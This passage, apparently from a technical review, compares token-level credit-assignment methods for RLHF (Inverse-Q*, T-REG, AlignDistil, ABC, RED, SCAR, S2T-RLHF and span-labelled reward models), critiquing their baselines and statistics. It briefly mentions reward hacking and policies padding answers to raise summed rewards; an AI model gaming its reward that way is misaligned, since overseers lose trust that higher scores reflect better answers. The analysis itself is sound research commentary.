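Inverse-Q* won more often than it lost in all twelve comparisons. Its lead over the prompted model is interesting because the contractors who talked to the models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* seemed to find context distillation slightly worse than prompting. Going past the prompt may explain the difference. Xia and colleagues tested several values of $\alpha$ for the two Vicuna models. The figures are wins minus losses against the original model, in percentage points.

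| $\alpha$ | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 24.6 | 23.6 | 26.2 | 28.4 | 32.2 | 25.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 17.8 | 20.0 | 20.8 | 26.2 | 27.8 | 28.6 |

Setting $\alpha=1$, which copies the prompted model, gives about three quarters of the best result for the 7B model and three fifths for the 13B model. Raising $\alpha$ further achieves the best results, though the 7B model's result falls at 1.5. Xia and colleagues recommend a value of about 1.4.

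The researchers also tested whether the gains carry over to BeaverTails-Evaluation, a set of prompts covering 14 kinds of harm. They rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64% of the available points.

| Model | Elo before | Elo after | Expected score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-SFT | 794 | 899 | 65% |
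| Vicuna 7B | 980 | 1064 | 62% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1055 | 1126 | 60% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 992 | 1037 | 56% |

Every model improved on prompts from a dataset it hadn't trained on. After training, Vicuna 7B scored 9 points above the original Vicuna 13B (1055) and 11 above Llama 3 8B Instruct (1053). Xia and colleagues point out that it overtook both, but leads this small correspond to an expected score of about 51%, so it is safer to call the three models level.

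The same table allows a comparison with preference training that the paper doesn't make. DPO on UltraFeedback, which turned Zephyr-7B-SFT into Zephyr-7B-beta, raised the score by 198 points, while Inverse-Q* raised Zephyr-7B-SFT's score by 105. On these prompts, DPO with a large set of labelled pairs gained almost twice as much as Inverse-Q* did without any, although Inverse-Q* comfortably beat the DPO baseline on the Anthropic prompts.

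Vicuna 13B improved on all 14 kinds of harm, most on self-harm, adult content and injustice. Vicuna 7B improved clearly on hate speech and laws but declined slightly on politics, animal abuse and violence. Xia and colleagues suggest that the declines arise partly from random variation in the judging and partly because the smaller model recognises harm less well in those areas. The second explanation fits how the method works, because if a model doesn't recognise a request as harmful, the principles barely change its probabilities and it learns little from the target. The results by category appear only in a radar chart without numbers, so the size of the declines is unclear.

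### The claim to match or exceed PPO

Inverse-Q* leads PPO, in wins minus losses, by 3.0 points for Zephyr 7B, 6.1 for Vicuna 7B and 15.8 for Vicuna 13B. The number of test prompts isn't given, but the percentages for Zephyr and Vicuna 13B are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500. The standard error of each lead would then be a little over 4 points, so the two methods would be hard to tell apart on the 7B models, and only the 13B result would be a clear win for Inverse-Q*.

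The 13B win over PPO may reflect a poorly trained PPO baseline. Inverse-Q* beat the PPO model by 15.8 points, but it beat the DPO model by only 8.8 and the prompted model by only 9.0. PPO may therefore have done worse than simply adding a prompt, although these gaps are noisy too. Xia and colleagues argue that PPO depends on complex tuning, but they don't report which reward model their PPO baseline used, how long it trained or how they chose its settings.

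Inverse-Q* did have the benefit of tuning. Its leads over the two original Vicuna models in the main results, 32.2 and 28.6 points, are the best results for each model in the table of $\alpha$ values, and Xia and colleagues measured the results in that table on the test set. Vicuna 7B loses 6.6 points when $\alpha$ moves from 1.4 to 1.5, more than its whole lead over PPO.

The judging may also favour Inverse-Q* for reasons unrelated to credit assignment. Its principles include giving extra background information, which tends to make answers longer. GPT-4-turbo is instructed not to favour length, but the results neither report lengths nor correct for them. The instructions also define the better response only by helpfulness and instruction-following, with no mention of harm, which makes them an odd basis for a claim about harmlessness.

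The evidence on training speed is a plot of average reward after each epoch, with a separate reward model, ArmoRM, scoring the two Vicuna models' responses to test prompts. Their average reward passed the PPO line at around epoch 2, after roughly 1,000 sampled responses, and levelled off at around epoch 6, after roughly 3,000. An epoch took 7 or 8 minutes on eight A800 GPUs, and a full run took about two hours.

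But PPO appears in the plot as a horizontal line with no learning curve, and its training time isn't reported, so we can't tell which method learns faster. Nor can we tell from the plot how large the final lead is, because the rewards are divided by their standard deviation across epochs. The levelling-off is expected from the loss, since the training signal vanishes once the policy reaches its fixed target. This gives the method some protection against reward hacking, because training doesn't push the policy past that target.

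One could also sample responses directly from the target, which requires running the original model twice for each token. If those responses scored as well as the trained policy's, the training would amount to building the effect of a good prompt into the model's weights, so that generating a response takes less compute. Xia and colleagues compare the trained policy with ordinary prompting but not with sampling from the target.

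The results that hold up despite these doubts are still useful. With no annotators and two hours of training, Inverse-Q* improved three open chat models and roughly matched a PPO baseline of unknown quality. All tests used English text and models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, limits that Xia and colleagues acknowledge.

### T-REG: token rewards as a correction to DPO

A few months later, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, also drew token rewards from the model's own reaction to prompts, but gave them a much smaller part in training. T-REG takes a finished response and shows it to the reference model with a request to rewrite it. One version of the request asks for a better answer (helpful, correct, coherent, concise) and another for a worse one. The reward for a token compares its probability under the two requests:

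$$\hat r_t=\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{better}},y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{worse}},y_{<t})}\right)-\frac12$$

If a token has probability 0.6 in a better rewrite and 0.2 in a worse one, the reward is $0.6/0.8-0.5=0.25$. The reward always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Two passes of the model over a response can score all its tokens.

Zhou and colleagues start from preference pairs, built in the same way as TGDPO's with ArmoRM as the ranking model, and add the token rewards to the DPO loss as an extra term of strength $c$. The plain DPO gradient pushes every token of the preferred response up and every token of the rejected response down with the same weight. T-REG multiplies that weight by $1+c\,\hat r_t$ in the preferred response and by $1-c\,\hat r_t$ in the rejected one, the same form that TGDPO uses inside its loss. The correction is mild. At the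 largest $c$ they tried, 0.5, the multiplier stays between 0.75 and 1.25, so a good token in a rejected response is still pushed down, only a little less.

The columns below give the length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the raw win rate on Arena-Hard, in that order.

| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Gemma 2 9B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 / 25.3 / 22.3 | 51.1 / 38.1 / 40.8 |
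| DPO | 47.0 / 46.0 / 35.9 | 68.9 / 66.9 / 58.6 |
| DPO with T-REG | 50.8 / 51.1 / 40.3 | 70.3 / 66.4 / 60.2 |
| SimPO | 52.5 / 47.1 / 33.1 | 73.5 / 70.7 / 63.0 |
| SimPO with T-REG | 53.8 / 48.8 / 34.4 | 74.5 / 70.5 / 64.2 |
| RTO | 49.2 / 47.2 / 37.6 | 67.6 / 68.7 / 63.1 |

T-REG added 4 to 5 points to DPO on Llama. The other gains were below 2 points, and the raw AlpacaEval score on Gemma fell slightly when T-REG was added to either base method. RTO did better than DPO with T-REG on two of the three Gemma measures. The experiment has no plain PPO baseline, so it can't show whether T-REG is a good alternative to PPO.

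The ablations on Llama also help show whether a prompt is a worse source of token rewards than a model trained on preferences. Replacing the prompted rewards with DPO-derived ones gave scores of 49.8, 51.0 and 36.9. The prompted rewards did about as well on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.4 points better on Arena-Hard. So contrasting prompts can at least compete with DPO as a source of token credit in a setting where pairs already decide which response should win.

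T-REG's results also depended on how strongly the correction was applied to each pair. The full method scales it by the same factor that DPO uses to emphasise pairs the model ranks wrongly. Without that scaling, the scores were 48.0, 46.3 and 35.1, hardly different from plain DPO. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether the rewards land on the right tokens. They examined three examples, including an answer in full capitals where the user wanted only an initial capital, and they list the lack of quantitative evidence as a limitation. Shuffling the token rewards within each response and retraining would be a simple check.

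### Later tests of extrapolated targets

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between Inverse-Q* and PPO. Neither T-REG nor the later AlignDistil includes Inverse-Q* among its baselines. However, some later work tests training towards a target beyond the teacher.

Yang and colleagues use the same weighting, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$ and a separately trained teacher in place of the prompted model. The expected update matches that of Inverse-Q* apart from a factor of 2, because the normalising constant in the target is the same for every token at a position and averages out. They report that values of $\lambda$ above 1 consistently beat plain distillation on mathematics and code, and that a student trained on several specialist teachers outperformed each teacher in its own field. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) uses the method as a baseline with $\lambda=1.25$,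 close to the 1.2 that Xia and colleagues chose for Zephyr. These results make it more plausible that extrapolating beyond a good teacher helps, but the teachers had already been trained to do the task, which makes them a stronger starting point than a model prompted with a paragraph of principles.

The closest test on alignment is in *AlignDistil* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *AlignDistil* builds its target from two models trained on UltraFeedback pairs, an ordinary DPO model and a reverse one trained with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The target starts from the DPO model and moves further away from the reverse model, with larger shifts at positions where the two disagree more. The student matches the target's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas Inverse-Q* uses only the token the policy wrote. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and style-controlled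 Arena-Hard scores, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge.

| Method | Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.4 / 3.6 | 14.4 / 14.8 |
| DPO with $\beta=0.01$ | 10.7 / 6.8 | 14.1 / 15.5 |
| PPO | 4.9 / 3.0 | 18.1 / 13.7 |
| RTO | 8.9 / 5.9 | 16.5 / 16.6 |
| AlignDistil, on the policy's own responses | 12.9 / 6.7 | 19.5 / 23.0 |

AlignDistil beats PPO on all four measures, though its 1.4-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen2.5 is within the noise. The table also includes an independent test of RTO, which beats PPO on three measures and loses on one. But PPO on Qwen2 scores below ordinary DPO on both benchmarks, so it was again a weak baseline. Also on Qwen2, DPO with a lower $\beta$ equals AlignDistil on Arena-Hard.

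AlignDistil's gains also depend on the reverse model. When Zhang and colleagues used the plain DPO reward, which is closer to what Xia and colleagues did with Zephyr-7B-beta, Qwen2.5 scored 16.5 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly below PPO's 18.1.

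## Dividing a response's score among its tokens

RTO, Inverse-Q* and T-REG get their token-level signal from a second model or a second prompt. An option that takes less compute is to keep the ordinary reward model and divide its score among the tokens, either equally or according to an estimate of how much each token contributed. PPO then runs as usual on the divided rewards. As with RTO's token rewards, dividing the score can help only where PPO's critic is wrong.

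### Equal shares and attention

A reward model is usually a transformer that reads the whole response and outputs the score at the last token. In each layer, the last position collects information from the earlier ones, and its attention weights set how much it takes from each. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to divide the score, a method they call Attention Based Credit (ABC). They take the weights from the final layer, average them over its parallel attention heads, and rescale them to sum to one over the response. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token $t$, its reward is

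$$r_t=m\,\alpha_t\,r(x,y)+\begin{cases}(1-m)\,r(x,y)&t=T\\0&t<T\end{cases}$$

plus the usual KL penalty. The mixing weight $m$ runs from 0, which is ordinary PPO, to 1, which divides up the whole score. The token rewards always add up to $r(x,y)$. The reward model calculates its attention weights anyway, so ABC needs no extra calls to it, but the policy and the reward model must split text into tokens in the same way.

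Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with an equal split on three tasks. The table gives the reward averaged over training, with 95% confidence intervals, so the figures reflect learning speed as well as final reward.

| Task and policy | PPO | Equal split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
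| Single-turn dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

ABC did clearly better on film reviews but made little difference on summaries. On dialogue, the task closest to ordinary RLHF, the equal split achieved 86% of ABC's gain over PPO, although it contains no information about which tokens matter.

This could be because distant rewards fade at low $\lambda$, as described in the section on RTO. At $\lambda=0.95$, with a critic that always outputs zero, the first of 100 tokens receives about 20% of the score under equal shares, but only 0.6% if the whole score is on the last token. Chan and colleagues also tested longer film reviews, forcing them up to 140–160 tokens. Ordinary PPO became unstable, while ABC and the equal split remained stable. Chan and colleagues did not search widely for settings, so a better-tuned PPO might have been stable too.

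On AlpacaEval 2, the judge preferred the ABC dialogue model to the PPO one 69.3% of the time. Chan and colleagues report no such comparison for the equal split, so it is unclear how much of this advantage came from attention.

There are good reasons to doubt that attention measures contribution. By the final layer, earlier layers have already moved information between positions, so a full stop at the end may hold a summary of the whole sentence. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a film review in which ABC gives significant credit to the final full stop and almost none to the important words before it. Attention weights are also never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the response's score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that ABC treats the good and bad parts of a response alike.

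The sign of a response's score is partly arbitrary. Adding 2 to every score fits the preference data equally well, but it could turn all of a poor response's token rewards from negative to positive. A critic can learn to subtract this constant, but the constant affects the updates until it does.

ABC also did badly when another team tested it on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, *RED*). With the original LLaMA 7B, PPO reached an average reward of 1.46 and ABC −0.43. With Llama 3 8B, PPO reached 3.97 and ABC 2.48, slightly below the model's 2.51 before reinforcement learning.

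### The change in score as each token arrives

RED, which its developers first called R3HF, gives each token the amount by which it changes the reward model's score:

$$\tilde r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{<t})$$

where $r(x,y_{\le t})$ is the score of the response up to and including token $t$. A transformer that reads from left to right produces an internal representation at every position in a single pass. Li and colleagues apply the reward model's output layer to all of them, instead of only the last, so RED needs no extra calls and no retraining. Like ABC, it can mix this reward with the ordinary final score, though full replacement usually works well.

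The example below uses invented scores and attention weights. The prompt is "How was the film?" and the response is "It was not bad". The prompt alone scores 0.1, and the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

| | "It" | "was" | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the text so far | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Ordinary PPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal split | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
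| ABC | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| RED | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

RED's rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt, so a constant added to every score cancels. RED is potential-based reward shaping, with the score of the text so far as the potential, so inaccurate partial scores don't change the best policy.

An accurate critic would also cancel RED's effect, as it does for any shaping. Li and colleagues prove this by showing that the shaped advantage equals the original one. They also cite Wiewiora's result that shaping with a potential is equivalent to initializing the value estimates at that potential. This suggests that RED has roughly the same effect as initializing PPO's critic as a copy of the reward model, which is already common. Wiewiora's result is for simpler algorithms than PPO, so it may not apply exactly.

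### Can a reward model score unfinished text?

The main objection to RED is that the −0.8 for "not" depends on scoring an unfinished response, while the reward model was trained only on comparisons of finished ones. Nothing in that training determines what it should output partway through a response. Even a sensible score for a fragment may differ from the most useful potential, which is the expected score of the finished response. A reward model might score "It was not" as a complete and rather poor answer. If the policy nearly always continues with "bad", the finished response will usually score well and the penalty is a mistake. Likewise, code without its closing bracket might score badly until the last character.

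How much harm this does depends on $\lambda$. With a critic that outputs zero and $\lambda=1$, "not" gets an advantage of $-0.8+1.3=0.5$, because the next token's reward reverses the mistake. The rewards from any token onwards add up to the final score minus the score of the text before that token. The partial score is therefore only a baseline, and a bad baseline adds noise but no bias. At $\lambda=0.95$, the advantage of "not" is still 0.44. But if the correction came 50 tokens later, only 8% of it would count towards the advantage of "not", which would be about −0.7.

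Li and colleagues reply that the split doesn't have to be accurate. To test this, they added random noise to every token's reward, then subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward so the sum didn't change. On Nectar, RED still beat ordinary PPO when the noise was as large as the normal variation between a response's token rewards. But this doesn't answer the objection, because random noise averages out over many responses, whereas a reward model that scores unfinished code too low will make the same mistake every time.

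Cao and colleagues note that their method assumes partial text can be scored, and that this assumption fails for rule-based rewards that check only a final answer. Zhang argues more broadly that a model's judgement of a token is only a proxy for the token's effect until someone checks it against what happens when the text continues. None of the papers on the four methods seems to report such a check. The test suggested earlier for critics on chat responses would also work here, with the fragment's score in place of the critic's value.

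### Results for RED

Li and colleagues trained three models on Nectar and on Reddit summaries (TL;DR). The last two columns show each method's wins minus losses against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by GPT-4.

| Data and model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | GPT-4 lead, PPO | GPT-4 lead, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA 7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Nectar, Llama 3 8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
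| Nectar, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA 7B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| TL;DR, Llama 3 8B | 1.88 | 1.99 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 1.67 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

RED reached a higher reward than PPO in every row, though by a negligible margin in the fourth. GPT-4's judgements are much less consistent. RED's lead grew greatly in the first row and by 13 to 18 points in two others, but did not grow in the other three. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 test prompts and a standard error of 5 to 7 points for most of these leads, so only the first row's result is clearly beyond chance.

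The second row is the most informative because the reward rose by 1.7 points while GPT-4's evaluation hardly changed. RED evidently helps PPO raise the reward model's score, but it doesn't always improve the responses. Li and colleagues also noticed this mismatch on the summaries. Their experiments don't include an equal split, so we can't tell whether the partial scores mattered or whether any early reward would have worked as well.

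A third experiment used separate reward models for helpfulness and harm. With Llama 3 8B and a version of PPO that learns how heavily to weigh harm, RED raised the helpfulness score from 15.4 to 16.6 and the share of safe responses from 51.6% to 57.3%. With LLaMA 7B and RLOO, an algorithm that replaces the critic with the average reward of other responses to the prompt, helpfulness also rose, but the share of safe responses fell from 44.2% to 37.0%, so dividing the rewards more finely didn't resolve the conflict between the two goals.

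### Average contribution over all orderings

RED credits tokens in the order the policy wrote them, so "bad" gets all the credit for reversing the review's sentiment. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, removes the effect of order by crediting each part of a response with the average change in score from adding it, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts.

Cao and colleagues use it in SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards). For a response of $N$ units, the reward for unit $u$ is

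$$\phi_u=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{u\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of other units, $|S|$ is the number of units in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when only the units in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the units in $S$ arrive before $u$. A unit's reward arrives at its last token, and SCAR can mix these rewards with the ordinary final one.

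In the film example, suppose "It was" is fixed and "It was bad" would score −1.5. The word "not" lowers the score by 0.8 if it is added first and raises it by 2.3 if "bad" is already there, so its Shapley value is $\tfrac12(-0.8+2.3)=0.75$. For "bad", it is $\tfrac12(-1.8+1.3)=-0.25$. The two values add up to 0.5, as they did under RED, but "not" now gets most of the credit because it reverses the meaning of "bad".

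Unlike attention weights, Shapley values can be negative. In the same film review where ABC rewarded the full stop, SCAR gives negative rewards to every word of "disturbing to sit through" and +4.0 to "moving". But SCAR relies even more heavily than RED on scores for incomplete text, because most of the sets are missing units from the middle. Cao and colleagues say the policy should ideally fill in the missing units and the scores should then be averaged, but in practice they replace the units with blank spaces, which produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

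Exact Shapley values for $N$ units need $2^N$ reward-model calls, or about a million for 20 units. To reduce this number, SCAR can treat phrases or sentences as units instead of tokens. It also arranges the units in nested groups and mostly adds or removes whole groups at a time. This approximation, the Owen value, needs on the order of $N^2$ calls, which is 400 for 20 units. On Reddit summaries, with one training run per method, SCAR with single tokens earned less reward per GPU-hour than ABC, but SCAR with phrases earned more than all the baselines.

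The main results are average rewards on test data over five random seeds.

| Task and policy | PPO | Equal split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Helpful dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR scored highest on all three tasks, and Cao and colleagues report that it also beat ABC. In about 1,000 comparisons for each task, language-model judges preferred SCAR's summaries to PPO's 61.2% of the time and its dialogue responses 56.3% of the time, a small but real gain for dialogue.

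A spread of 0.00 over five reinforcement learning runs is hard to believe, especially beside the 0.86 for PPO on film reviews. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the equal split did worse than PPO on film reviews and better on dialogue. Cao and colleagues found the opposite on both tasks, although they used the same implementation for both. Part of the reversal may be because one set of figures averages over training and the other comes from the end of it. Even so, the benefit of an equal split seems to depend a lot on details of the training.

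### Does the best policy stay the same?

The ABC and SCAR papers both claim that dividing the score leaves the best policy unchanged because the division is a form of potential-based shaping. But the shaping theorem doesn't apply to ABC as stated, because it requires a potential that depends only on the text so far. ABC's potential for a partial response is the final score multiplied by the attention weights so far, and both the score and the weights depend on tokens the policy hasn't written yet.

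A weaker version of the claim is true, because every response keeps its original total reward and so the policy with the highest expected total is the same. However, PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards. Ignoring the earlier rewards is harmless only if they are already fixed, but in ABC and SCAR they depend on later tokens.

The film example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose "It was not good" scores −1.0 and "It was good" scores 1.5. After "It was not", the right choice is "bad", which scores 0.8. But the Shapley value of "good" in that position is $\tfrac12(1.2-0.5)=0.35$, compared with −0.25 for "bad". PPO counts only this last reward when it updates the last token, so it pushes the policy towards "It was not good". The low score is attributed to "not", whose value drops to −1.65, so the policy eventually learns to avoid "not" instead of learning how to finish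 the sentence.

Leaving part of the score on the last token can prevent this. In the example, a mixing weight below 0.75 makes "bad" the better choice again. RED doesn't have the problem, since "bad" receives 1.3 and "good" receives −0.5, which preserves the 1.8-point gap between the finished responses. An equal split doesn't reverse any choice here, but it gives the last of four tokens only a quarter of the score, while that token's KL penalty stays at full strength.

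### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that finer credit can make training less stable, because preference labels are noisy and apply to whole responses. They think people judge a response by its sentences, whereas most tokens mean little on their own. Their method has three steps:

1. It makes up to three variants of each sentence by deleting one word at a time, preferably a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and measures how the score of the whole response changes. From these changes it fits an influence vector for the sentence, and a formula based on Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing a joint gain fairly, turns the vectors into shares $\omega_s$ that sum to one.
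2. A small network, which trains alongside the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Token $t$ gets a fraction $c_{s,t}$ of the share, so its weight is $w_t=\omega_s c_{s,t}$.
3. The method multiplies the response's advantage $A$ by a bounded factor that depends on the weight:

$$A_t=A\left[(1-\kappa)+\kappa\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the adjustment. For example, suppose a response has a four-token sentence with 70% of the credit and a six-token sentence with 30%, and each sentence's credit is split evenly among its tokens. The ratio $w_t/\bar w$ is then 1.75 for tokens in the first sentence and 0.5 for tokens in the second. With $\kappa=0.5$ and no clipping, the factors are 1.375 and 0.75, which average 1 over the ten tokens.

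A ten-sentence response needs up to 30 extra reward-model calls. Deleting a single word leaves the text almost complete, so the reward model's input is closer to the text it was trained on than it is with SCAR's blanks. But the method fits the influence vector, which has as many entries as the sentence's embedding, to at most three observations.

The sentence and token shares add up to the original score, but PPO uses the rescaled advantage, which keeps the same average over a response only until clipping takes effect. Since the factors depend on the whole finished response, nothing guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

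The shares also measure how sensitive the score is to a sentence, regardless of whether the sentence raises or lowers it. If two sentences' influence vectors are at right angles, the formula gives them shares in proportion to the vectors' lengths. A sentence whose words lower the score can then get as large a share as one whose words raise it by the same amount, and in a good response PPO will reinforce both. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is unstable partly because most token advantages have the same sign. But S2T-RLHF multiplies a single advantage by nonnegative factors, so it can't give two tokens in the same response advantages with opposite signs.

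The experiments trained Gemma-2-9B with a 2-billion-parameter reward model on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. The table gives S2T-RLHF's win rate minus its loss rate against each opponent, in percentage points. The last two opponents are versions of S2T-RLHF that each use only one of its stages.

| Opponent | GPT-4o-mini as judge | 7B reward model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 16.5 | 11.6 |
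| ABC | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| SCAR | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Sentence shares only | 19.1 | 4.9 |
| Token shares only | 7.0 | 8.7 |

S2T-RLHF wins every comparison, though only barely against SCAR. The second judge is a larger model related to the reward model used in training, so it isn't fully independent. The judges' results also differ on which stage matters more. GPT-4o-mini rated the sentence-only version less favorably than ordinary PPO, which fits poorly with the claim that sentences are the natural unit of credit.

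Most of the evidence on stability concerns splitting the score among tokens without the sentence stage. When Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed the KL settings, the token-only version was more prone to early instability than the sentence-only version. They also saw token-level methods collapse at higher learning rates.

They are weaker evidence that S2T-RLHF is more stable than ordinary PPO. No method collapsed in the main runs, so there was no clear failure to fix. S2T-RLHF earned the highest reward but also drifted furthest from the reference model, while ordinary PPO drifted least. Elsewhere the paper says S2T-RLHF avoids the larger drift of the token-only version, but it describes training curves in which S2T-RLHF drifts more. S2T-RLHF did have the steadiest training signals in summary measures over three seeds.

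Some of that stability may come from the bounds on the factor, which limit how far any token's advantage can move from the response's advantage. Training with random weights within the same bounds might be just as stable, and comparing it with the full method would show how much the bargaining and the sentence structure contribute.

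## Reward models trained on labels for words and spans

Some researchers directly collect information about which parts of a response people liked, which dividing up an existing score doesn't provide. They ask people to mark the faults in a response, or ask a language model to correct or criticise it, and train a reward model on the results. PPO then receives rewards throughout the response instead of only at the end. Any gain over ordinary PPO could come from the earlier rewards or from the extra information in the labels, so the two need separate tests.

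### People marking the faults

Wu, Hu and colleagues introduced the idea in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). They hired workers to check answers that T5-large, a small language model, had written to factual questions using a few supplied passages. The workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and incorrect or unverifiable facts. They recorded missing information for the answer as a whole, because an omission has no position in the text.

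Three reward models learn from these labels. One classifies each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons as relevant or not, and another classifies each sentence as factually correct or not. Both use the ordinary classification loss, which is minus the log of the probability given to the worker's label. The third scores the completeness of the whole answer and uses the same pairwise loss as a standard reward model, on pairs derived from the workers' corrections. PPO's reward for token $t$ is then

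$$r_t=\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)$$

plus the usual KL penalty, where $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment $j$ for reward model $k$. The two classifiers output +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for one with an error. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

Each segment receives its own reward, so the total depends on the number of segments. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas adds $0.5-0.3=0.2$, so padding can increase the total. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight to 0.2, answers became 11% longer on average. Without the relevance model, answers became 76% longer, and the policy copied much of the extra text from the passages.

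Two workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed on relevance for 83% of segments and on facts for 92% of sentences. About half the segments in the relevance training data contained an error, so chance agreement on relevance would be around 50%. The classifiers were less reliable than the workers, with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance and 77.8% for facts. Always answering "no error" on facts would be right about 68% of the time if the test sentences had the same mix as the training data.

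Marking one answer took a worker about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as comparing four answers to the same question. At that rate, labels for the 2,853 training questions cost about $4,700. However, Wu and colleagues chose 15 workers from about 70 submissions to a qualification test and monitored them throughout, so feedback from ordinary users would probably be noisier.

On 200 test questions, annotators preferred the new method's answer 30.5% of the time and ordinary PPO's 24.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. That 6-point lead has a standard error of about 5, so it could be chance. The new method's lead in completeness was clearer, at 19.5% to 9.5%. But the PPO baseline's reward model picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, so it gave PPO little to learn from, regardless of where the reward was placed.

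### Edits as token labels

Language models can produce labels much faster than people. Xu and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude-2 the less preferred response from each pair in AlpacaFarm, a public environment for testing preference training. They asked it to make the response more helpful with as few changes as possible. *TLCR* (token-level continuous reward, 2024) also gives GPT-4 the preferred response and has it identify why that response was better before editing the rejected one.

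TLCR then derives labels from the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It labels removed or replaced words as negative, new words as positive, and unchanged words as neutral. The table applies this rule to part of an example from Xu and colleagues, treating each word as one token. In the example, the user wanted the proverb about having loved and lost rewritten with a different literary device.

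| Original | Label | Edited | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a flame and | neutral | a flame and | neutral |
| lost | negative | been | positive |
| it | negative | singed | positive |
| than never to have | neutral | than never to have | neutral |
| been | negative | felt | positive |
| burned | negative | its | positive |
| | | warmth | positive |
| at all | neutral | at all | neutral |

The labels mark where the editor changed the text, which is only a rough guide to what was wrong with it. The word "it" gets a negative label only because the surrounding phrase changed, and "been" is negative in one place and positive in another. If an edit only adds a missing sentence, the original text gets no negative labels.

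Xu and colleagues don't train on these labels directly. Their reward model gives each token a score $r_\phi$, and the loss compares the averages for the edited response $y'$ and the original $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t}r_\phi(s'_t,y'_t)-\frac1T\sum_t r_\phi(s_t,y_t)\right)$$

If the two versions have the same length and the unchanged words score the same in both, those words cancel and only the changed ones matter. But the loss doesn't require the unchanged words to score the same. Words after an edit follow different text, so the model can score them differently, and it could even put the whole difference on the last token. Edited pairs only make it easier to learn which words matter.

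The averaging also makes the reward for length partly arbitrary. Adding 0.1 to every token's score doesn't change the loss, but PPO sums the token rewards, so a 200-token response would gain 20 points.

TLCR does train on the token labels. A model called the discriminator, built from Llama 2 7B, reads the text up to and including a token and outputs the probability $D$ that the token is positive. The loss is

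$$\mathcal{L}=-p_t\log D-(1-p_t)\log(1-D)$$

with a target $p_t$ of 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. The reward is $2D-1$, which runs from −1 to 1. If a token in a given context is positive in 30% of cases, negative in 10% and neutral in 60%, the best $D$ is $0.3+0.5\times0.6=0.6$ and the reward is 0.2. This is the share of positive labels minus the share of negative ones, so the reward is the average label.

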